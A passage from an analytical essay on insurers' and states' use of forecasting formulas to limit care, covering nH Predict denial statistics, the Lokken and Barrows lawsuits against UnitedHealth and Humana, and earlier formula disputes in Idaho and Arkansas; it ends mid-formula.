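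UnitedHealth's reversals are especially hard to interpret. *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a MedPage Today story, quotes figures from the full report showing that the insurers reversed 2,313 of 2,445 appealed skilled nursing denials. UnitedHealth received 42 per cent of these appeals and reversed 99.7 per cent, upholding about three of roughly 1,030 appealed denials. Either almost every appealed denial was wrong, or the company was granting appeals without much regard to their merits. In the second case, the reversal rate is a poor measure of how many denials were wrong, and it is unclear why the company issued denials it would not defend. The other insurers together reversed about 91 per cent, so high reversal rates were not unique to UnitedHealth.

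Reversal rates are also a poor way to rank insurers. For inpatient rehabilitation, they ranged from 14 per cent at Humana to 86 per cent at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. Humana may have made fewer mistakes, or it may have been more reluctant to correct them. If two insurers each wrongly deny 100 patients who then appeal, and one reverses 86 of those denials while the other reverses 14, the first has the higher reversal rate but treats its members better.

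A reversal also comes too late to undo all the harm. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average. AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates* reports, citing HHS OIG, that 17 per cent of patients who appealed a skilled nursing denial waited ten days or more for a decision. Many of them wait in hospital, where they may owe a daily charge and lose strength.

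The insurers' associations object that the data are two years old and that plans have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorisation requirements or requests across all their markets. They also say the reports leave out waste. Snowbeck notes an earlier HHS OIG estimate that traditional Medicare paid inpatient rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. That estimate is a good reason to check requests for rehabilitation, but it does not explain why insurers reverse nearly every skilled nursing denial that someone appeals.

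### naviHealth's share of the denials

naviHealth processed half of all the requests for skilled nursing admission and denied 14 per cent of them. Plans that handled requests themselves denied 11 per cent, and other contractors denied 9 per cent. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the plans reversed 97 per cent, which led HHS OIG to ask whether plans train and oversee their contractors properly.

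Some of the gap could come from differences between patients. Insurers and their contractors denied 40 per cent of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home, but only 11 per cent for everyone else. A contractor that received more requests for nursing home residents would have a higher overall denial rate even if it applied the same standards as the others. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote in a July letter to UnitedHealthcare that naviHealth's denial rate for these residents was nearly 50 per cent higher than other insurers'.

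These figures are evidence about naviHealth's decisions, but not necessarily about nH Predict. The company says it had stopped using the tool for admission requests by June 2024. If so, the higher denial rate has some other cause.

The senators also wrote that the disparities their subcommittee had reported in October 2024 "either endure or have grown worse". UnitedHealthcare's trend is more mixed. Its skilled nursing denial rate was 12.6 per cent in 2022 and 12.9 per cent in June 2024, a difference too small to mean much when one figure covers a single month. Humana's skilled nursing rate rose more, from 6.3 to 13.5 per cent, if the two investigations counted requests the same way. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate fell from 71.4 to 66 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation and from 83.7 to 71 per cent for long-term care hospitals.

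### Admission requests and continued stays

The Inspector General's figures all concern patients who wanted to enter a facility. There seem to be no comparable public national figures on decisions to end coverage for patients already in one, although length-of-stay forecasts matter most in those decisions.

Figures on refused admissions are a poor substitute for figures on coverage ended during a stay. When a plan refuses admission, the patient is usually still in hospital, and the hospital has staff who can appeal and wants to free the bed. When a plan ends coverage during a stay, the patient or her family has little time to appeal and may have to pay for the extra days if they lose, so the appeal rate could easily be lower. The reversal rate could differ too, because the Quality Improvement Organization decides these appeals and, unlike the plan, has no reason to give in to avoid a further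 review. Reversals by an outside reviewer are therefore better evidence of mistakes than reversals by the plan, though they still cover only appealed cases.

The senators asked UnitedHealthcare for the missing numbers for each year since 2023: how many termination notices it gave to members in skilled nursing facilities, how long those members had been there when notified, how many appealed and how many won. They also asked how many of those who won later received another notice, and how soon. Repeat notices matter because an appeal counts as successful even if the patient gets a new notice four days later and gives up. The letter set a deadline of 28 July 2026.

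Complete answers would give a range for continued stays like the ones in the table, but they would not show how many unappealed terminations were wrong.

### Measuring error directly

Finding that out requires reviewing cases that nobody appealed. The insurer, or preferably a regulator, would draw a random sample of all coverage decisions, including approvals. Two clinicians who work for neither the insurer nor the facility would read each patient's records up to the date of the decision and judge whether the patient met Medicare's coverage conditions. They should not see the forecast, the insurer's decision, the result of any appeal or what happened to the patient later, because any of these could sway them. A third clinician would settle disagreements, and the number of disagreements would show how much the conditions leave to judgement.

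A random sample of 400 denials is large enough to be useful. If 20 per cent of denials are wrong, it will usually give an estimate between 16 and 24 per cent, which is far more useful than a range of 17 to 99. Records can be incomplete, so an independent nurse could also examine some of the patients in person on the day they receive a notice. The sample should also include patients who went home near the forecast date without a denial, because their families may have arranged the discharge around that date.

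Reviewers who include approvals can report several error rates that people easily confuse. Suppose an insurer makes 1,000 decisions about continued stays. It ends coverage for 60 patients, 20 of whom still qualify, and continues it for 940, 90 of whom no longer qualify. A third of the denials are wrong, but only 2.3 per cent of the patients who still qualify lose their coverage, and 69 per cent of those who no longer qualify keep it. All three figures are correct, but a patients' lawyer would quote the first and an insurer the other two.

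In an April 2022 report based on individual cases, HHS OIG found that insurers had denied some requests for post-hospital care that met Medicare's coverage rules. According to its *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024), HHS OIG plans to review medical records again for a sample of recent requests and expects to finish the series in fiscal year 2028. That review should show how many of the admission denials were wrong, but it will not cover patients whose coverage ended during a stay.

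A review of records can establish whether a patient was entitled to more care, but not whether losing it harmed her. Finding that out requires following patients after they leave and recording whether they fall, return to hospital or become able to look after themselves again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend tracking patients' outcomes instead of relying on a model's accuracy, but warn that comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction can mislead because other things change at the same time. For example, the pandemic began in the year UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

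A cluster-randomised trial, in which some caregivers are randomly chosen to get the model and others are not, has been proposed as the best test of whether forecasts act as limits. An insurer could randomly choose which of its care coordinators see the forecasts, then compare their patients' covered days, wrongful terminations of coverage and health three months later. If the forecasts only help families to prepare, both groups of patients should receive about the same amount of covered care, and those whose coordinators saw the forecasts should have smoother discharges. If the forecasts act as limits, more patients in that group should lose coverage while they still qualify.

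An insurer could also protect its model from the ratchet by exempting a small random group of patients from the limit and retraining only on their stays. In the log-normal example, exempting 500 of 10,000 patients would let the insurer estimate the average need with a standard error of about 0.6 days. The exempt patients would receive an average of 4.8 more days of needed care than under a limit of 20.4 days, so the insurer would pay for about 2,400 extra days in total.

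## The lawsuits over nH Predict

Patients have brought two proposed class actions over nH Predict, one against UnitedHealth Group in Minnesota and one against Humana in Kentucky. Judges in both cases have let some claims proceed, but their rulings so far concern which claims the patients may bring and what evidence they may see. Neither court has ruled on whether the tool determined anyone's coverage.

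The Minnesota case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, eight patients or their representatives allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse or end care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune that the allegations are unfounded and that medical directors make the decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). Six of the eight patients have since died, and their estates or families are pursuing the claims.

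### Three patients' histories

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. He spent a month in a nursing facility without physical activity while the bones healed. In late June, his doctor replaced the splint with a removable boot and said therapy could begin. UnitedHealth covered his care from 1 July to 20 July, about 19 days, and then told him that more days were not medically necessary. The family appealed and lost. They paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in the facility in July 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth ignored a therapist's notes recording weakness and reduced mobility. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) accepts the dates of coverage but denies that the company failed to review the notes.

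Glennette Kell damaged an artery in her leg in a fall in August 2023. Surgeons immobilised the leg with a metal frame and pins, and her doctor referred her to a skilled nursing facility for about three months. Two weeks after she arrived, UnitedHealth notified her that coverage would end on 16 September. She appealed to the outside reviewer, KePRO, which reinstated her coverage on 27 September. She alleges that by then she already had a second denial letter, dated 26 September. She appealed again after another notice on 5 October, but KePRO upheld the decision on 10 October and again on 24 October. She says she still could not walk and paid about $10,000 to stay. UnitedHealth denies that she was unfit to go home.

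KePRO's two decisions could both be right, even though they came only 13 days apart. Medicare's test depends on the patient's needs at the time, and someone waiting for a leg to heal may need a lot of help without needing skilled care every day. Kell's history also shows that winning an appeal may not settle much when the plan can issue a new notice within days.

Carol Clemens collapsed in December 2023 from methaemoglobinaemia, a condition in which the blood carries too little oxygen. She entered a skilled nursing facility on 18 December, and her doctor prescribed about a month of therapy. Ten days later, UnitedHealth notified her that coverage would end on 2 January. Livanta, another outside reviewer, rejected her appeal the next day. The complaint states that she could not eat solid food, say more than a few words or walk without help. She went home on 3 January, fell on the 6th, and was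 in hospital with a brain bleed by the 9th. UnitedHealth denies that leaving the facility caused the fall, and says it does not know enough about the hospital stay to confirm it. After she returned to the facility, the plan covered 16 more days before ending coverage again. Livanta upheld that decision too.

The complaint does not give an nH Predict forecast for any of the eight patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's employees refuse requests for the reports, calling them proprietary. Without the forecasts, nobody outside the company can check whether coverage ended on the date the tool predicted.

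### Outside reviewers and other settings

According to the complaint, outside reviewers upheld at least five of UnitedHealth's decisions to end skilled nursing coverage for these patients and reversed at least five. Jackie Martin won two appeals in two weeks, then received a third notice and went home without appealing. Frank Perry lost appeals in May and December 2023 but won two in early 2024.

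The five decisions that reviewers upheld are evidence that those patients no longer met Medicare's conditions, at least on the records the reviewers saw. They are not evidence about how UnitedHealth reached its decisions, because a reviewer looks at the patient's need for care and could uphold a decision that nobody at the company had properly considered.

Some of the disputed denials may have had nothing to do with nH Predict. Perry's complaints include refusals of care in inpatient rehabilitation facilities, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool. Darlene Buckner's bill of about $67,000 seems to come mainly from a hospital stay, but nH Predict forecasts the care that follows one. UnitedHealth also refused to let William Hull enter a skilled nursing facility in July 2023 and refused Buckner the same in November, but naviHealth says it stopped running nH Predict reports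 for such requests in May 2023. If these accounts are accurate, the patients' strongest examples are those in which coverage ended during a stay in a skilled nursing facility, as it did for Lokken, Kell and Clemens.

### The February 2025 ruling

UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the whole case, arguing that the patients had not finished Medicare's appeals process and that federal law displaced their claims, which all rested on state law. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on both arguments in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

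A patient whose claim arises under the Medicare Act must normally pursue her appeals to a final decision before going to court. None of these patients had done so. They argued that they were challenging the process, not the denials, but Tunheim held that their claims clearly arose from denials of benefits, so the requirement applied.

He then waived it. The patients allege that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal, and that it pays the few claims that get close to the last stage. If that is true, almost nobody could obtain a final decision. Tunheim also accepted that patients who go without care while they wait can suffer harm that later payment would not repair. At this stage he had to treat the allegations as true, so he did not find that UnitedHealth behaves this way. His waiver could be challenged on appeal, because courts consider three grounds for a waiver,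 the patients met only two, and the appeals court for the region has not settled whether all three are necessary.

The second argument concerned preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law on certain subjects. Under the Medicare Act, the federal standards for private plans override "any State law or regulation" that applies to those plans, except laws on licensing and solvency. Before 2003, they overrode only inconsistent state laws, so states could add to the federal rules. Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims on this ground: unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, negligence, unfair insurance practices and unfair competition. Deciding many of them would have required the court to evaluate Medicare's own standards instead of the company's documents (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025).

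The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth gives its members an Evidence of Coverage, which sets out the plan's terms. According to the patients, the company promised in it that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, based on whether the care is appropriate and covered. Tunheim held that a court could read the contract to decide whether UnitedHealth had kept this promise, without applying a state standard to matters that Medicare regulates. When UnitedHealth later asked him to clarify the ruling, he confirmed that the patients could sue only over breaches of the document's terms.

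### Who made the decision

The ruling greatly narrows the patients' case. They must now show that UnitedHealth broke its promise about how it makes decisions. The accuracy of the forecasts and each patient's need for care are no longer central.

Suppose the woman with the broken hip loses her coverage on day 17. If a medical director read her records carefully but misjudged her condition, she should win an appeal, but UnitedHealth kept its promise about who decides. If the director approved whatever date the tool produced, the company may have broken that promise, even if she no longer needed skilled care. In either case, the accuracy of the tool's forecast doesn't determine whether the company kept its promise.

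The difficult cases lie between these two. A director might open the file, see a 17-day forecast, and give it some weight along with the therapist's notes. UnitedHealth describes the issue as whether it used nH Predict "in place of" its physicians, which suggests that a physician's involvement is enough to defeat the claim. The patients can reply that the promise also covers the basis for the decision, so a physician who mainly followed the forecast did not base the decision on the appropriateness of care. Tunheim has not said how much reliance on a forecast would be too much, and the case could depend on the answer.

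According to the 2025 opinion, UnitedHealth denied "any use of nH Predict". The company has since told the court that naviHealth uses the tool to plan discharges and help set review dates. In 2025 it presumably meant that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. The difference between that and denying any use matters if a forecast can affect coverage by determining when a review takes place.

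### What UnitedHealth must hand over

In August 2025, UnitedHealth proposed dividing the exchange of evidence into two stages. The patients would have to show that nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases before seeking evidence about other members. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused (*Order*, 2025). She reasoned that much of the evidence would bear on both stages, and that if the patients succeeded at the first, they would have to go through the process twice.

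The two sides still disagreed about what the patients could see. Elkins resolved most of the dispute in a March 2026 order (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its design goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
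| Money | Savings on care after hospital that it projected when buying naviHealth | Its overall value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | The same records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI review board's records on nH Predict and the members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Policies | Those for skilled nursing facilities since 2017 | Those for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |

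UnitedHealth must also hand over documents from government investigations into its use of AI in these decisions. It had objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. Elkins disagreed because a change after that date in how the company trained, paid or disciplined its staff could be indirect evidence of the tool's purpose.

Most of this evidence could help show who made the decisions. A projection of how much naviHealth would save by shortening stays would suggest a motive, and disciplinary records could show what happened to coordinators who let patients stay longer than forecast. The exempted material would be more useful for testing whether the forecasts were accurate. Without it, an expert for the patients will probably be unable to rebuild the model or find out, for instance, whether it underestimates stays for people who live alone.

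Elkins also cited the Senate subcommittee's figures on UnitedHealth's rising denial rate, which are weak evidence about the tool's effect. But she only had to decide whether the documents were relevant, and she left for later the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

UnitedHealth originally had until 29 April to produce the material (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). Elkins later extended the deadline without objection from the patients (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*). By 10 August, neither side had questioned any witnesses under oath.

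### Damages and the filed-rate defence

Even if UnitedHealth broke its promise, the patients must still show what they lost. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes two ways of measuring the loss. One is compensation for the effects of the breach, which could presumably include care that a patient had to pay for herself. The other is a "price premium", the extra amount members paid for their plans because they expected physicians to make the decisions.

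The second measure led to a dispute in August 2026. Each year, a private plan sends CMS a bid based on its expected monthly spending per member, and CMS compares the bid with a benchmark for the area. If the approved amount is above the benchmark, members or other payers make up the difference. If it is below, the plan returns part of the difference to the government and spends the rest on extra benefits. The patients asked for UnitedHealth's bids. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients' theory is that these bids misstated how much care members would use. For example, a plan would receive too much if it priced 20-day stays while expecting to pay for 15.

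UnitedHealth calls this theory baseless and wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine against it. The doctrine bars courts from awarding damages based on the difference between the price a regulator approved and the price it might have approved if the company had behaved properly. It is meant to stop private lawsuits from changing prices that a regulator is responsible for. The patients objected that UnitedHealth was raising the doctrine too late, since they had disclosed the price-premium theory in July 2024. They also cited an earlier case in which Tunheim refused to apply the doctrine because the insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator.

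Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, and UnitedHealth filed its amended answer three days later. Her ruling only lets the company raise the argument. Whether it succeeds may depend partly on what UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict.

The price-premium theory is also harder to apply to the many members of private plans who pay no monthly premium. The complaint lists Kell's premium as $130 a month, but UnitedHealth says it was zero. If the company is right, she did not overpay through her premium, and Medicare presumably paid any excess.

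### *Barrows v. Humana*

Five plaintiffs, including the estate of Joanne Barrows, make similar allegations against Humana, which also hired naviHealth. They brought eight claims and conceded during the case that the Medicare Act preempts three of them. In August 2025, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead, including the contract claims. The opinion describes Humana as using nH Predict to make coverage decisions, but this description comes from the complaint, and the judge had to accept its allegations as true when ruling on the motion.

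Humana had urged the judge not to follow the Minnesota ruling. Its *Defendants Response to Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) argues that waiving the appeals requirement would be an error under the law that applies in Kentucky. It also objects that the Evidence of Coverage is part of how CMS regulates private plans, so a court that enforces the document does not avoid federal standards. The second objection is serious, but it would be stronger if CMS had required the disputed promise than if the insurer had chosen to make it.

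The Kentucky judge reached much the same result as Tunheim through different reasoning. She held that the contract claims did not need to go through Medicare's appeals at all, because the patients could prove them without showing that any denial was wrong. As she read the complaint, the patients paid premiums for individual assessments and received assessments by nH Predict instead. They were suing on behalf of everyone who bought a Humana plan, including people who never asked for care. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reports that she rejected Humana's preemption argument for similar reasons.

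Tunheim had concluded from a similar complaint that the patients ultimately objected to losing their coverage. This seems closer to what happened to people like Clemens, who wanted more days in the facility, not a refund. The Kentucky approach has a practical advantage for patients because they do not need to show that the appeals process is futile, but it may limit what they can recover. The judge noted that the contract claim, as drafted, did not appear to seek damages for wrongly denied care.

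### Whether the patients can sue as a class

Neither lawsuit can compensate a large group of people unless the court certifies a class, which allows a few plaintiffs to represent everyone in a similar position. For a class seeking damages, the questions its members share must predominate over those that differ from member to member. UnitedHealth denies that certification would be appropriate.

The patients' best argument for a single trial is that UnitedHealth treated its members alike. If every member's contract contains the same promise, and naviHealth used the same tool, training documents and length-of-stay target nationwide, one trial could decide whether that system left the real decisions to physicians. The court would not need to examine internal emails, for example, again for each member.

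UnitedHealth can argue that the facts differ from one denial to the next. One medical director may have spent an hour on a patient's records, while another may have copied the forecast. Some patients won their appeals, some lost, and others never appealed. If the court has to establish what the director read before ending each patient's coverage, thousands of separate inquiries could outweigh the questions the cases share.

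Suppose coverage ended for 1,000 people, and group statistics proved that the forecast effectively decided 600 of the cases while physicians decided the other 400. That would be strong evidence of a common practice, but it would not identify the 600. The patients would then have to draw conclusions about individuals from a group, which is the step they accuse UnitedHealth of getting wrong. They could avoid it by proving that the system itself broke the promise to all 1,000, but that would be harder if physicians really did decide 400 of the cases.

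The choice of damages also affects how much the class members have in common. To compensate people for care they lost, the court would probably have to decide whether each of them still qualified for it, which brings back the medical questions that the contract claims had avoided. The court could calculate an overpayment for everyone at once, which makes this the easiest theory to prove for a whole class, but it is also the most exposed to the filed-rate defence and the furthest from the harm the patients describe. It may give little to those who paid thousands of dollars to stay in a facility.

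The patients must also define the class so that the court can identify its members. In the Minnesota complaint, the contract claims cover members denied benefits "due to" the use of nH Predict. To decide whether a person belongs to this group, the court would first have to decide whether the tool caused her denial, which is much of what the trial is about. It would be easier to use company records to identify a group such as all members whose skilled nursing coverage ended after naviHealth had run a forecast. The complaint allows the patients to revise their definition.

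Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reports that another judge in the same Minnesota court refused to certify a class against UMR, a UnitedHealth company, because the method for identifying class members was not rigorous enough. The patients' expert had tried to infer from claims data why their doctors had ordered certain tests. The nH Predict patients may be better placed if naviHealth kept a record of every forecast, since they would not have to infer whether the tool had been run.

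*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires the patients to ask for certification by 31 December 2026. UnitedHealth's response is due on 4 March 2027 and the patients' reply on 5 April. The deadline for motions that could end the case before trial is 29 July, and both sides must be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, because in September Elkins told both sides to propose extending the remaining deadlines.

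If the court refuses to certify a class, the named plaintiffs can continue on their own. The complaint says UnitedHealth's decisions cost families from about $5,600 to roughly $150,000, the amount for Lokken's family. The patients argue that few people could afford to bring a case like this individually for such amounts.

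## Other programmes that turned averages into personal limits

The courts hearing the nH Predict cases have not examined how accurate the tool is. In an older Idaho case, a federal judge did examine the records behind a formula that set disabled people's care budgets, and held that the formula was too unreliable to be constitutional. Arkansas also used a formula to set hours of home care. In the 1990s, insurers used published goals to question how long patients stayed in hospital.

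### Hospital stay goals in the 1990s

Milliman & Robertson, the actuarial firm now called Milliman, began developing guidelines for hospital care in the early 1980s. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Myth and management in American hospitals*, the work was prompted by a physician who had been trying to cope with Medicare's hospital payment system. That system pays hospitals a largely fixed amount per stay, which rewards short stays. As managed care spread, the guidelines became the most widely used of their kind.

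Each guideline gave a "goal length of stay" for a condition. Relias Media's *Even the best can't compete with M&R* reported that the firm acknowledged basing this goal on treating the ideal patient, so it was not an average. The goal worked as a limit when an insurer treated it as the normal stay. Medical Economics describes a patient with heart failure whose doctor keeps him in hospital four or five days longer than the best case, as most doctors would. The health plan's case manager might then call the doctor to ask why the patient was still there. California Healthline's *HMO SUITS* reported that many insurers used the guidebooks to decide how much care to pay for.

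Several studies compared the goals with actual stays. One found that children in New York State in 1995 generally stayed in hospital longer than the goals, according to Children's National Medical Center's *Study Finds That Length of Hospital Stay Guidelines May Be Inadequate* (2000). The study excluded the longest 2 per cent of stays, so a few very sick children cannot explain the gap. The research company HCIA-Sachs examined more than 3.5 million children's cases from 1998. For bacterial meningitis, the goal was 3 days and the average stay was 8.5. Even at the company's 100 top hospitals, the average stay was shorter than the goal for only one of 36 conditions.

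Hospitals may have been keeping children longer than necessary, so these gaps do not prove that the goals were too short. *Inpatient care for uncomplicated bronchiolitis* (2001) gives better evidence because it also recorded treatment. The goal for this common lung infection was one day. The children stayed 2.8 days on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3, and no hospital in the study met the goal. Monitored treatment continued past the second day, so at least some of the children were not simply waiting to go home. If the lengths of stay followed a log-normal distribution, an insurer that questioned every stay beyond the goal would have questioned about six in seven.

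*The Milliman-Robertson Length of Stay Debate*, a defence of the guidelines, compares the goal to par in golf, which most players routinely fail to reach, and urges paediatricians to resist insurers who misapply the goal. That is a reasonable way to read a best-case goal, and naviHealth has similarly called its predictions "estimates only". But the publisher's intention does little to help a patient whose insurer stops paying.

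### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. About 3,600 people were taking part when several of them sued the state in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. An assessor visits each participant every year and fills in a form about her needs. For toileting, the assessor chooses between independent, supervision, assistance and total support. Software then converts the answers into a dollar amount.

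The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) shows part of one woman's calculation. The software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments based on the form to reach her budget.

The state's health department had calculated these amounts with a regression on assessments and paid claims from 2009 and 2010. The formula therefore estimated what Medicaid usually spent on people with similar assessment answers. Spending, like a recorded stay, does not measure need. Idaho already used individual budgets at the time, so some people's claims may have been low only because an earlier budget had capped them.

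The state's rules made the result an explicit limit. A participant had to plan her services within the budget and acknowledge that it was "a fixed amount". If the department refused part of her plan and she appealed, the hearing officer could send the plan back for reconsideration but could not raise the budget.

The dispute began in July 2011, when Idaho changed the formula's variables, weights and starting amount, and many people's budgets fell (Midpage's 2015 summary of the appeal). Courthouse News reported that the starting amount dropped by more than half, from $54,965 to $24,476. Budgets probably fell by less than that, because larger additions for particular needs could offset some of the drop. ACLU of Idaho's *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2014) alleges that one woman's budget fell by 19 per cent, from $42,491.58 to $34,238.30, and that her notice gave no reason. A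 federal appeals court held in 2015 that such notices were inadequate.

### What the judge found

In March 2016, Judge Lynn Winmill examined how the department had built the formula. The department started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and others had incomplete or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, or 21 per cent of the original number. Winmill put the unused share at 66 per cent, apparently without counting the first 1,300.

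The department argued that 733 records were still enough to be statistically significant. They might have been if the others had dropped out at random, but the department's own analyst found that the area around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there. If care in that area cost more or less than elsewhere, the formula would set the wrong budgets for its residents, and adding records from other areas would not help. Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors made undiscovered ones likely.

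The department had never checked how many participants Idaho's formula gave too little. An analyst there estimated up to 10 per cent, or 360 people, and a manager estimated about 15 per cent, or 540 people. In the log-normal example, a limit set at the mean would give 38 per cent of people too little, so Idaho's formula may have been more generous than that, or the staff may have guessed too low.

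In its defence, the department pointed out that the average participant used less than her authorised budget. Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics". The department's statistic was also weak evidence, because participants could spend less than their budgets but not more.

Staff used to reconsider budgets on request and raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed. The department then abolished these reviews. The figure shows that human reviewers often reached a different answer from the software, but, as with appeals against insurers, it does not show how many budgets were wrong overall.

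The department knew it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so. A manager testified that the department had intended to test the formula regularly but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

Appeals did little to make up for this. Managers could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase, and managers gave no reasons when they refused. A few points on the assessment could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but participants could not use their scoring booklets at a hearing because the publisher held the copyright and wanted them kept confidential. In all, 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative, and the department paid no one specifically to help them appeal.

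The US Constitution prohibits a state from taking away someone's benefits without due process. To decide how much process is due, courts weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and whether further safeguards would help, and what those safeguards would cost the government. Under this test, a formula that makes many errors needs a better system for correcting them. Idaho had neither tested the formula nor given people a workable appeal, and Winmill held that the unreliable formula itself violated due process.

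He did not prohibit formulas, and wrote that he was not requiring perfection. He ordered the department to produce four plans: to improve and regularly test the formula, to define "health and safety", to let participants use the scoring booklet in appeals, and to find each participant a suitable helper before confirming a cut.

### A replacement that is years late

The two sides settled later that year. In ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016), the department agreed to replace the formula and aimed to finish within 24 months of a first meeting with its consultants. According to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, participants would also get copies of their assessments and clearer budget notices.

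The department chose a new assessment, but its publisher would not let participants see the user's manual. A magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from them throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic" (ACLU of Idaho). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in civil contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. He called part of the decision a close call because the department had made serious efforts and nobody seemed to have foreseen the trouble over the manual. By September 2025, the department had narrowed the choice to three assessments, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. The participants' lawyers wrote in a November 2025 update that the state had not yet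 put a new system in place (ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*).

In the meantime, each participant keeps the highest budget she has had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The department still runs the old formula, but uses the result only if it is higher than that budget. So an error in the formula can no longer reduce anyone's care. This protection costs the state money, because people whose needs have fallen since 2011 also keep their old budgets.

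### Arkansas's home-care hours

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help a disabled person received with tasks such as dressing and bathing. The state then switched to a method called Resource Utilization Groups, which used the answers to an assessment to sort people into groups and set their hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services said that CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, had approved a merged home-care programme on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool.

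Seven people sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent. A cut of that size would reduce 40 hours of help a week to about 23. A court temporarily blocked the reductions, and the state's supreme court upheld that order in November 2017, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The judges accepted that the plaintiffs would suffer irreparable harm and were likely to win.

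In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula for anyone in the programme, about 8,000 people (Associated Press (2018)), because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. The state brought the formula back with an emergency rule, and Griffen held the department in contempt, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state supreme court overturned the contempt order in April 2019. Two dissenting justices thought the department appeared to have circumvented Griffen's original order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

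These rulings concerned harm, public notice and the emergency rule, and did not decide how many hours anyone needed. A 43 per cent cut is alarming for someone who depends on help to get out of bed, but the size of the cut alone does not show whether the nurses had awarded too many hours or the formula allowed too few.

### The case for a formula

After Griffen's ruling, Arkansas considered letting nurses set the hours again. CMS refused, and an official wrote in an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". This is easier to reconcile than it may seem with CMS's requirement that private Medicare plans assess each patient individually, because a formula can use an individual assessment. Medicare's rules also set conditions that a reviewer can check, whereas it is harder to write a rule for whether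 someone should get 23 or 27 hours of help with dressing and bathing.

CMS was reasonably concerned that a person's care could depend on which nurse visits, if one would give her 20 hours and another 35. A formula removes that difference. One comment in the Florida Agency for Persons with Disabilities' *iBudget Algorithm Public Comments* describes equalising funding among people with similar needs as a primary function of such an algorithm, but notes that the agency's own report acknowledged a lack of valid data on many variables that might have been useful. In practice, a formula gives equal amounts to people with similar recorded needs, even if their actual needs differ. The model that forecast 20 days for every patient was perfectly consistent, although half of them needed 14 days and half needed 26.

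Whether a formula is more accurate than a nurse depends on how much needs vary within a group and how much nurses' awards vary around each person's true need, both of which a state could measure. Suppose people in a group need 30 hours a week on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If everyone gets 30 hours, the typical error is 8 hours. Nurses who are right on average would do better than the formula if their typical error were 6 hours, and worse if it were 10.

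The state could also combine the two. With s for the spread of needs within the group and n for the nurses' typical error, the best weight for the nurse's figure is

s² / (s² + n²)

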